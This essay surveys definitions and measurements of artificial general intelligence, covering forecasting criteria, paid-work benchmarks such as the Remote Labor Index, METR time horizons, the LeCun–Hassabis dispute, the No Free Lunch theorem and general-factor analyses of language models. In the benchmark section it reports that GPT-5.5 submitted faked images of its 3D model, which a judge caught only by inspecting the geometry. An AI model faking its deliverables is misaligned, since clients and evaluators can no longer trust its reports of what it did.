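Other proposals specify which tasks count. In 2022 Gary Marcus listed five: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen (which requires a robot), writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and turning mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. AI has made great progress on the last. Hinchcliffe (2026) reports in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that an Anthropic system of about 1,000 agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Morris and colleagues accept that failing some of these tasks may show that a system is not an AGI, but they doubt that passing all five would show that it is one.

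Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test in which an AI receives $100,000 and must turn it into $1 million within several months. This requires a long series of steps in the real world. But a system might pass the test with one lucky investment, and Morris and colleagues worry about giving an AI profit as its only goal.

Forecasting sites need exact criteria, because someone eventually has to decide whether the forecast event has happened. Metaculus, one such site, asks when the first "weakly general AI" will appear. A single unified system has to pass four tests:

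- a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award in a contest between chatbots
- the Winograd Schema Challenge, which consists of questions such as what "it" refers to in "The cup would not fit in the box because it was too small"
- the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admissions exam, at the 75th percentile of human students, working from images of the pages
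- the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which the system has to learn from the screen and explore through all 24 rooms.

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports a February assessment by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI. In his view, GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd test and GPT-4 the SAT, which left the Atari game as the only remaining test.

The question requires a single system, so three passes by three different models do not satisfy it, although later models could probably repeat all of them. The SAT condition allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, which outsiders can't verify for a model trained on much of the internet. In July 2026 Metaculus still listed the question as open, with a median forecast of September 2027.

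The remaining test, an old Atari game, shows a weakness of such lists. By September GPT-6 Astra was finishing unfamiliar games without instructions, so this one game is an odd reason not to call it general AI. A test can also remain unpassed because nobody has tried it under the right conditions.

Metaculus has a stricter question, with a median forecast of November 2030. Its criteria, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, include a two-hour Turing test in which the judges ask difficult questions, exchange images and audio as well as text, and try to identify the machine. The system must also be able to control a robot. Both questions are about "general" AI, but their medians are three years apart.

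### Freelance projects and office work

Researchers can also test AI systems on work that people are paid to do. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced GDPval, a set of assignments from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with that of a human expert, without knowing which is which. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at launch, as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of the comparisons.

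A month later, the best score on another test of paid work, the Remote Labor Index, was 2.5%. The test consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, 3D modelling, video, audio and data analysis. Together, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The median project took a person about 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI, which created the test with the Center for AI Safety. The two benchmarks have the same purpose, so the gap between their first scores shows how much the choice of work affects the results.

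On the Remote Labor Index, an AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to complete the project by itself. People then compare the result with a professional's version. As Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains, the "automation rate" is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good. The leading scores have risen quickly:

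| Date | System | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figures come from Anthropic's published comparisons, which Hinchcliffe cites. The best score has doubled about every three months, but that can't continue, because two more doublings would take it past 100%. Hinchcliffe also warns against reading 41.3% as the share of the world's jobs that AI could take over.

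The rise has other causes besides better models. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July results, describes software in which a second agent acts as a demanding client. This agent opens the files, checks them against the brief and sends the work back for correction until it accepts the work or the money runs out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, while the other models had a limit of $50. The $150 limit is not far below the median price of $200 for a human freelancer, so cost can still decide whether the AI is worth using.

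The judging is expensive because people have to do it. The Center for AI Safety tried AI judges, which ranked the models in roughly the right order but overstated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of its 3D model, and a judge could detect this only by opening the model and inspecting its geometry.

Scale AI chose freelance work because each project is self-contained and comes with a clear brief, a price and something to deliver. These features make the projects easy to test but unlike many jobs, in which an employee often has to find out what the task is, whom to ask and what happened last time. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both benchmarks along with a third, APEX-Agents. They expect rising scores to go along with practical usefulness, but don't think high scores would show that AI could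 take over whole professions.

Epoch AI, which published Brand and Burnham's review, tried to include more of this by testing models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Hong (2026) later tested six models, including two newer ones, for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

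A model can meet most of the criteria and still produce work that no employer would accept, such as a report with correct figures and clear charts but an unsound conclusion. The Remote Labor Index gives no partial credit, so it comes closer to the charter's requirement to outperform people. Partial credit better indicates how much work a person would still have to do to correct the result.

### How long a task a model can finish

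METR, the organisation where Kinniment and colleagues work, measures tasks by how long they take skilled people. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. To find this length, researchers time human experts on many tasks and estimate how the model's chance of success changes with the human time, according to foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*.

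Suppose a model has a time horizon of 27 hours and its odds of success halve whenever the task gets twice as long. At 27 hours the odds are even. They are two to one at 13.5 hours, a 67% chance, and four to one at just under seven hours, an 80% chance. An employer who needs work to be right four times out of five would therefore trust this model with about a day's work, not three. (The time horizon also does not measure how long the model itself takes, which may be much less.)

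Kinniment and colleagues reported on November 20, 2026 that the best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. Time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, are doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. METR needed new tasks because most of the original ones had taken people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

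METR also added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. None was useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning is easiest to use where a computer can check the answer, which may explain why coding has advanced faster. But Kinniment and colleagues find that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

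A time horizon measured on software tasks doesn't apply to other work. 新智元 reports that on the Remote Labor Index, projects that took people longer were not harder for AI. Half of the projects took a professional 11.5 hours or less, so if length made them difficult, a model with a 27-hour horizon should complete more than half of them. The best model completes 41.3%. METR chose its tasks to find out how far AI can speed up AI research, and they are much better suited to that question than to measuring performance on the charter's "most economically valuable work".

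### Narrow products and collections of tools

The case for defining AGI by work is that work affects people's lives. A government preparing for unemployment needs to know which jobs machines can do, and it can act on that knowledge without defining intelligence. Testing machines on the work itself also avoids the uncertainty of predicting job performance from scores on mental faculties, such as the ten that Burnell and colleagues describe.

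Tests of work can also show whether AI improves gradually or in jumps. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 ratings from experienced workers, who judged AI's performance on more than 6,000 tasks drawn from a US government list of occupations. They found that AI improves continuously across many tasks and rarely jumps ahead on a few. If that continues, AI will approach "most" work gradually, and the date it qualifies as AGI will depend heavily on how work is counted. The tasks were all text-based ones that language models can attempt, so the finding may not hold for physical work.

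Critics such as Hendrycks and colleagues object that economic value is a poor sign of generality, because narrow products like the iPhone also earn billions. *Pathways to AGI* adds that Google's search engine has recalled more facts than any person for at least a decade, and that a spreadsheet calculates faster than any accountant, yet nobody calls either AGI. This objection is decisive against the $100 billion threshold, because a popular enough phone could meet it. It is weaker against the charter, because neither a phone nor a search engine can do *most* economically valuable work.

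The charter's definition is harder to apply to a collection of narrow tools. Suppose engineers wrote a separate program for each of a thousand occupations, and together the programs outperformed people at most paid work. The charter refers to "systems" in the plural, so the collection might qualify even though each program could do only one job. Metaculus excludes such a collection by requiring a single unified system, and Morris and colleagues exclude it by requiring the ability to learn new skills. They also want a benchmark that keeps adding tasks, since a program written for last year's list would fail on the new ones.

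On the Remote Labor Index, the same model attempts architecture, audio and data analysis, even if the software around it helps, so today's scores do not come from such a collection. But the difference between one machine and a thousand programs matters more to some people who use the term than to others. It makes little difference to workers who lose their jobs, but a company with a job that nobody has done before could not use the thousand programs until an engineer wrote another one.

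## The argument that no intelligence is general

Yann LeCun says that general intelligence does not exist. He called the idea "complete BS" on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He thinks people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence only seems general to humans. In a reply on X the same month, Demis Hassabis said LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

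### Whether human intelligence is specialised

LeCun's main example is chess, which he says humans are terrible at. Looking ahead means exploring a huge number of possible move sequences, and people are too slow and have too little memory to do it well. In February 2026 he, Judah Goldfeder and two colleagues developed the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human player ever, is good only by human standards, because a program that beats him is no longer particularly hard to write. They add that many animals do things that humans cannot do well, such as finding their way by echolocation.

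Goldfeder and colleagues consider two reasons for calling human intelligence general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do a wide range of things, such as planning and abstract thinking. They reply that the same adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The other is that people can train for almost any job, whether medicine or plumbing. This is closer to their own view, but they argue that people adapt well only to the kinds of task that mattered in evolution. They say both reasons define generality by what humans do and then treat humans as the model of it.

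Their examples mostly show that humans are not the *best* at chess, or that most people are not the best at music. Whether people can do many kinds of things is a separate question. A chess engine that beats Carlsen and can do nothing else is still the standard example of a narrow system. People also learned calculus, though evolution did not prepare them for it. Hassabis similarly found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the 747.

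### General and universal intelligence

Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which Legg and Hutter define as success across all computable environments. Hassabis calls a system general if its architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He compares such a system to a Turing machine, and regards both human brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines. Elon Musk publicly agreed with him.

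A person with enough paper could in principle work through a chess program by hand and choose the same moves. If the program needs a billion steps per move and the person does one step a second without stopping, each move takes about 32 years. That delay doesn't matter under Hassabis's definition, while LeCun's complaint about human chess is largely about speed and memory.

Goldfeder and colleagues replied that humans have neither kind of intelligence, so they were not confusing the two. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they consider far from obvious, its limited memory, time and attention let it handle only a tiny share of possible problems. Simple arithmetic supports this claim. A rule that decides on a loan from the answers to 30 yes-or-no questions has to cover about a billion combinations of answers. Most of the possible rules follow no pattern, so a person could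 learn one only by memorising about a billion decisions.

Hassabis's criterion is also easy to meet. With unlimited memory and the right program, an old home computer can carry out any computation too, so generality in this sense does not distinguish it from a human mind. People are impressive because they learn so much from limited time and data, and his definition does not account for those limits.

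Hassabis and LeCun disagree less about the facts than their language suggests. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will eventually be as intelligent as humans in all domains, but adds that "it's the word general that I just don't agree with".

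### The No Free Lunch theorem

LeCun's case also rests on a mathematical result from the 1990s. Suppose someone has tasted several kinds of berry and has to say which of two new kinds are edible. There are four possible patterns of true answers. The table gives the number of correct guesses for two ways of guessing:

| True answers | Guess "yes, yes" | Guess "yes, no" |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 2 | 1 |
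| yes, no | 1 | 2 |
| no, yes | 1 | 0 |
| no, no | 0 | 1 |
| **Average** | **1** | **1** |

The other two ways of guessing also average one correct answer out of two. Experience with the earlier berries does not help, because all four patterns remain equally likely whatever those berries were like. David Wolpert and others proved more generally that, averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems, every learner gets 50% of unseen cases right (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*).

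The result depends on treating every pattern as equally likely. Suppose instead that berries in the area tend to be alike, so that after several edible ones there is a 70% chance that both new kinds are edible and a 10% chance of each of the other three patterns. Guessing "yes, yes" now averages 1.6 correct answers, compared with 0.4 for "no, no".

Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data resemble the second case. Data drawn at random almost never have a pattern. At most about one string of bits in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Real datasets compress far more than that, so a learner that prefers simple explanations has an advantage in very different fields. To test this, the researchers turned tables of data, on subjects such as flight delays, into images and gave them to neural networks designed for vision. The networks generalised well even though the tables had no spatial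 structure. The researchers conclude that a single flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can solve a wide range of problems.

LeCun draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He told Manyika that any system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently, and linked this to almost everything being random by any measure of complexity. He is right about the space of all possible tasks, but if most of the tasks people care about are learnable, the theorem does not show that one system cannot learn them all.

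Legg and Hutter had already answered this objection in 2007 by pointing out that their measure does not weight all environments equally. They allowed that another theorem of this kind might limit how well any *computable* agent could score, though they knew of none, and wrote that such a result would suggest their definition was too broad.

### Three tests for a definition

Goldfeder and colleagues nevertheless use the No Free Lunch theorem to reject definitions that cover everything computable. They require a definition to be feasible, meaning that a system could in principle satisfy it. It must also be internally consistent, so a definition that claims generality has to be truly general. Finally, it must be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress. They find that each of these definitions fails:

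| Definition | Test it fails | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: matching a well-educated adult | Consistency | Human cognition is not general |
| Hassabis: nearly any cognitive task humans can do | Consistency | It covers only humans, and leaves out physical tasks |
| Chollet: efficiency at acquiring skills | Consistency | He himself calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense" |
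| Morris and colleagues: broad range and human-level performance | Feasibility | Finite resources do not allow direct performance on so much |
| Legg and Hutter: goals in a wide range of environments | Feasibility | No finite system can be strong in every computable environment |
| OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work | Consistency and assessability | It covers only some tasks, and the list keeps growing |

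They also argue that if a system spread a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, it would have almost none for each. But one skill can serve many tasks, as when one method of addition handles every sum. Legg and Hutter's formula also doesn't require an agent to succeed in every environment, since it only gives each agent a score.

The first two tests together rule out every possible definition of AGI, because a definition that covers all tasks is infeasible and one that covers fewer is not truly general. The second claim depends on taking "general" to mean "unlimited", but people don't usually use the word that way. A general hospital, for example, treats many kinds of illness but still sends some patients elsewhere.

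Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that their dispute is only about words. They answer that a misleading name for a field's goal does harm, partly because it encourages researchers to imitate humans and overlook valuable tasks that no human can do. Researchers could avoid that harm by adding such tasks to the definition and keeping the name.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose *superhuman adaptable intelligence* (SAI) instead. An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. It does not need to have these skills in advance, and the measure of its intelligence is how fast it acquires them. They acknowledge that Chollet's definition is the most similar to theirs, but they reject his use of human intelligence as the benchmark. They favour world models and self-supervised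 learning, in which a system learns from the structure of data without human labels, but neither is part of the definition.

They expect the best systems to be specialists. AlphaFold made dramatic progress by concentrating on protein structure, and training one model on several tasks can make it worse at some of them. They therefore think that the AI that predicts protein structures should not also fold laundry. But they allow that a single system might match the specialists if it sent each task to a specialised part of itself. Someone who judged that system by its results would see one machine with both skills, so by allowing this exception they concede much of what defenders of general intelligence want.

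Adaptation speed is also hard to assess, because the result depends on how much each task counts. Suppose system A learns to read X-rays in two days and to repair boilers in 20, while system B takes eight days for each. B is faster on average if the two tasks count equally (8 days against 11), but A is faster if X-rays count for 80% (5.6 days against 8). Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the tasks outside human ability to those with "utility", but don't define the word. They mention economic value and societal agreement as possible standards and regard the choice as largely separate from their argument, although in this example it determines which system is more intelligent.

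Speed by itself also rewards built-in knowledge, which Chollet's formula corrects for and the SAI measure does not.

### One agent and two sets of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes the choice of tasks part of the definition. He considers it incomplete to call a system an AGI without specifying the tasks, like calling a shop "nearby" without saying what it is near. The speaker must specify which tasks can come up and how often, how to score them, and what resources the system may use. The system must then meet nine requirements, including breadth, the ability to adapt within a task, and confidence that matches its success rate.

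Majumdar's main theorem is that the same agent can be an AGI for one distribution of tasks and not for another. His proof takes a task that the agent does well and one that it does badly, puts each in a distribution of its own, and sets the pass marks between the agent's two scores. This is an extreme case, because a single task can't test generality. It exposes a gap in his formal requirement of breadth, because a chess engine could meet that requirement if every task were chess.

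A more realistic example is an assistant that can do any office task but no plumbing, under a definition that tolerates failure on 5% of tasks. The assistant meets the breadth requirement if plumbing makes up 3% of the tasks, but not if it makes up 10%. Majumdar says that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can determine whether an agent meets the requirement. But his proof needs a change larger than the tolerated failure rate, here 5% of the tasks, so it does not show that. A smaller change would be enough only for an agent already close to the limit.

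He also calls it a "category error" to predict when AGI will arrive without specifying the tasks. The Metaculus questions avoid much of this problem by listing what a system has to do. Another of his theorems is that no program can read the code of every possible agent and always decide correctly whether it is an AGI. Evaluators can still test a particular agent by fixing a distribution of tasks, drawing tasks from it at random and estimating how often the agent fails.

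### Which tasks count, and how much

Anyone who defines AGI by goals or tasks has to decide which environments count. Goldfeder and colleagues list four possible scopes: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, and anything important that humans can do. Legg and Hutter chose the first, and OpenAI's charter is closest to the last. A definition limited to what humans can do excludes abilities that no person has, while one that covers everything includes success in environments that nobody will ever meet. Restricting the scope to important tasks avoids both problems, but then someone has to decide which tasks are important and to whom.

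The definition also needs weights for different tasks. Even a benchmark that averages its results has weights, since adding ten programming tasks makes programming count for more. Giving every conceivable problem the same weight is not neutral either. The No Free Lunch theorem rests on that assumption, under which someone who tastes the first berries learns nothing about the next ones.

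## Whether abilities explain success on tasks

The choice of tasks would matter less if almost every demanding task required the same abilities. Cognitive and goal-based definitions would then pick out roughly the same systems. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar case, proposing that perception, memory, language and the other abilities people associate with intelligence can all arise from maximising reward. Richard Sutton, who calls having a goal the essence of intelligence, co-wrote the paper.

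### The squirrel and its nuts

The main example in "Reward is enough" is a squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger. It has to see which nuts are good, control its paws to collect them, plan where to hide them and remember where they are. It may also have to bluff about the hiding places so that other squirrels don't steal the nuts. All these abilities help the squirrel to eat, so it doesn't need a separate goal for each one.

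A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would need many of the same abilities. It would have to tell clean plates from dirty ones, remember where they go and perhaps persuade children to make less mess. Silver and colleagues think that many other rewards, such as survival time or freedom from pain, would produce similar abilities. If they are right, the choice of goals hardly matters in a rich enough environment, and success in such an environment is good evidence that a system has the whole list of abilities.

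Silver and colleagues claim that abilities appear even when trainers do not reward them directly, which goes beyond the trivial point that trainers can produce a behaviour by rewarding it. They cite AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had worked separately on openings, tactics and endgames, and had great trouble combining them. AlphaZero learned all of these together, found new openings and played safe when it was ahead. But Go is a simple environment, and everything AlphaZero learned there was about Go.

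The hypothesis also concerns agents with limited memory that must act in real time. A lion can attack while the agent is still working out whether to run. Block's lookup table and AIXI are therefore not counterexamples, although both score extremely well on Legg and Hutter's formula.

### Objections to reward as an explanation

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and criticizes the paper for repeating it instead of offering specific evidence. Stephen Hanson told Sutton that the paper seemed like a white paper, in a conversation transcribed in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). Slides from a McGill University course call the paper a thought experiment. That description is fairer, since a thought experiment can be useful without new data, but it cannot establish that the hypothesis is true.

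The squirrel example has this gap. A squirrel that buried nuts everywhere and found them by smell could also eat all winter, with much less memory. A robot with a camera in every cupboard would not have to remember where the plates go. Success requires some way of getting the reward, but not necessarily the one a person would expect. Fewer shortcuts work as the environment becomes more varied, but the hypothesis doesn't specify how varied it has to be.

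Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, denies that reward maximisation can explain knowledge, perception, language or social intelligence. He calls the idea a "reductio ad lucrum", a reduction to profit. He traces it to *Homo economicus*, the imaginary person in economics who always maximises gain, and says that it overlaps with radical behaviourism. *Reward is enough*, the paper he criticises, already contains a partial answer to the charge of behaviourism. It defines knowledge as information inside the agent, so its account isn't limited to rewards and behaviour.

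Innate knowledge is harder to explain by reward. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had time to learn anything, and Silver and colleagues accept that such knowledge cannot come from the animal's own experience. Evolution can supply it to a gazelle, but a robot would have to get it from its builders. Language models also acquire much of their knowledge by predicting text, before developers train them with rewards. This does not refute the hypothesis, which claims that reward is enough, not that it is necessary.

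### The general factor in people

Even if success requires many abilities, these could be separate skills or expressions of one general ability. Psychologists have argued about this since Charles Spearman proposed a general factor, g, in 1904. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac report that people's scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and that g accounts for 40% to 50% of the differences in scores.

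*Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* describes g as a universal finding. Two different sets of varied tests rank people in much the same order, but it is still not known why people who do well on one test tend to do well on others.

People's scores on different tests may correlate because of a common cause, such as the speed or efficiency of a person's brain, that affects performance on every test. In their 2016 process overlap theory, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway argue instead that each test uses several mental processes and that different tests share some of them. The scores can then correlate without any single general ability.

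Suppose there are nine unrelated processes, and each of three tests depends equally on six of them:

| Test | Processes it uses |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Rotating shapes | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| Number series | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 |

Any two of these tests share three of their six processes, so their scores have a correlation of 3/6, or 0.5. Factor analysis would find one general factor that accounts for half of the variation in scores, about as much as it does in people. But no process contributes to all three tests, so the general factor summarises the scores without causing them, much as a price index summarises prices.

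In Kovacs and Conway's theory, the processes that overlap most are executive ones, such as keeping a goal in mind. These processes are also bottlenecks, so one weak executive process can make a person with excellent specialised skills fail many different tests. DeepMind's framework makes a similar prediction for AI systems, and Burnell and colleagues cite Kovacs and Conway when describing how the faculties in their framework overlap.

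### A general factor across language models

Ilić and Gignac looked for the same pattern in language models. They started with 3,862 models from a public repository, removed those too similar to one another and kept 591. They used 12 tests, which covered common sense, arithmetic, mathematics, reading and knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the differences in scores.

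They had also expected four narrower factors, based on CHC theory, but that model did not fit the data. They found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

Larger models tended to have more general ability, with the steepest gains below about 10 billion parameters. The correlation between general ability and the number of parameters was 0.54, so a straight-line fit would account for about 29% of the differences between models. The number of parameters is only a rough guide to the computing power used in training, which also depends on how much text the model processes.

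The general factor may be stronger in models than in people partly because models can take very long tests without getting tired, which makes their scores more reliable. The tests were also more alike than those in a full human battery, and none covered spatial ability. But this similarity does not seem to fully explain the difference, since even the verbal tests in a standard human battery correlate with each other at only 0.55 to 0.60.

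Two studies from 2026 found an even stronger factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute collected scores for 39 models, 19 of which had results on all five of his core benchmarks. Later models are better at almost everything, so he repeated the analysis after removing the average improvement over time.

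| Source | Models | Tests | Differences due to the general factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% (77% without the time trend) |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable because Krakauer's method, principal component analysis, gives higher figures than factor analysis. In the example with nine processes, it would give 67% instead of 50%.

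*AI Cartography* (2026) points out that many leaderboards are built on the assumption that each benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability. These results are strong evidence against that assumption, but they leave room for narrower abilities. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the first factor analysis of language models, in 2023, used three factors and fit poorly, partly because the sample was small. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found one general factor, but some pairs of tests, such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which both rely on knowledge, had more in common than that factor could explain.

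Krakauer thinks models are becoming more specialised. On four benchmarks, the general factor accounted for 92% of the differences among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The later group contained only four models, which he acknowledges is too few to confirm the change.

He also reports trade-offs between the benchmarks. Once he removes the general factor, the five core benchmarks mostly correlate negatively, with an average of −0.24, but most of this follows from arithmetic. His general factor is nearly a plain average of the five scores, and subtracting the average from each score leaves remainders that add up to zero, which alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The two pairs of tests that still correlate positively are more informative: competition mathematics with advanced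 science (0.59), and simple word problems with programming (0.53).

### Correlations across models and integration within one

Gignac and Szodorai have proposed using "artificial general intelligence" for this pattern of positive correlations, whatever level of ability the systems have. On that definition, a group of very weak models could show general intelligence. Ilić and Gignac use the more cautious term "artificial general ability" for their result. They did not test spatial ability, and they think the models' performance may reflect what they were taught more than intelligence.

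A correlation across models also does not show whether the abilities work together inside any one of them. Rich hospitals tend to have better surgeons and better scanners than poor ones, so the quality of surgery and scanning will correlate across hospitals even if the two departments never work together. Similarly, a developer with a large budget can improve a model's programming, mathematics and medical knowledge, and the scores would rise together even if each skill depended on a separate part of the network.

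Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* raises the possibility that developers are simply improving everything at once. It suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and has not leaked into the training data, then checking whether its scores correlate with the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell what is unusual for them. Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping collections of text and that companies optimise for well-known benchmarks, whereas people are not bred to do well on vocabulary tests.

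Factor analysis can also fail to detect that a model's abilities work together. A hundred copies of a model that combined its abilities perfectly would get almost identical scores on every test. With almost no differences to correlate, the analysis would find no general factor.

Better evidence would come from changing one ability within a single model. If training improved only the model's ability to keep track of steps, and it then got better at both algebra and travel planning, both tasks would probably depend on that ability. *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2025) isolates a similar ability by asking models to follow the rules of a simple imaginary computer, one step at a time. Across 12 models, scores on this test correlated at 0.88 with average performance on three mathematics and science benchmarks. This fits the idea that the benchmarks depend on following steps,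 but the comparison is between different models, and better models would probably do better on all of these tests anyway.

### Rating the demands of a question

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) assess each model without comparing it with others. They rate how much of each ability a question demands, then find the level at which the model starts to fail. They choose the abilities in advance instead of discovering them by factor analysis (*ADELE technical blog*).

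Of the 18 scales, eleven cover abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover knowledge of different fields. The other two measure things that make a question harder without requiring more of any ability. *Volume* reflects how long a competent person would need, so ten easy sums have a higher volume than one. *Atypicality* is how unlikely it is that the question has appeared before, for example in a textbook. A separate figure gives the chance that a random guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

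Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", with a description and three example questions for every level. In one well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the task is to say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample and agreed on a level for each question. The model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with theirs. The ratings also showed problems with some benchmarks. For example, one set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also required a good deal of several other abilities.

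To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers keep only the questions that place no higher demand on any other scale. They plot the model's success rate at each level of demand and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences.

Ability measured this way differs from an ordinary test score. Llama's ability of 4.3 is based on 3,785 questions, of which it answered 62% correctly. If hundreds of copies of the hardest questions were added, its score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would not change. Adding new models to the comparison would not change Llama's ability either, though it could change the results of a factor analysis.

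### Predicting success on new tasks

Zhou and colleagues illustrate a prediction with four unnamed abilities. With names added, it might look like this for the puzzle about Sally:

| | Spatial reasoning | Understanding other minds | Everyday knowledge | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Question's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The model will probably fail, because the question requires level 4 in understanding other minds and the model is only at level 2. More everyday knowledge would not help, since the model already has more than the question requires. Raising its understanding of other minds to level 4 would give it a roughly even chance of success.

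To make their predictions, the researchers used a statistical method that learns from the ratings and each model's past results. They compared it with two methods that use the text of the questions. One represents the words as lists of numbers that reflect their meanings (embeddings), and the other is a small Llama model with extra training to make these predictions.

The table gives averages for 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones. Each figure is the chance that a method predicts a higher probability of success on a question the model gets right than on one it gets wrong. Guessing would give 0.5, and so would using a model's average accuracy, since that predicts the same probability of success for every question.

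| Method | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Llama with extra training | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings predicted success no better than the Llama model, but they did better when the tasks or benchmarks were new. They also gave more accurate probabilities. On new benchmarks, their predicted success rates were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 11 or 12 for the other methods.

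The advantage almost disappeared for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model Zhou and colleagues tested, the ratings scored 0.710 on new benchmarks and the Llama model scored 0.704. They suggest that the battery has too few very hard questions, since o1 answered 84% of the battery correctly. The problem would be worse for the much stronger models of late 2026.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the version published in *Nature*, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B will succeed on new tasks. For comparison, GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions in the 2025 battery correctly, so always predicting success would have been right 71% of the time. The 2025 version also gives a figure of 0.88 for GPT-4o, but that figure is for familiar tasks and uses the measure in the table, not the share of correct predictions.

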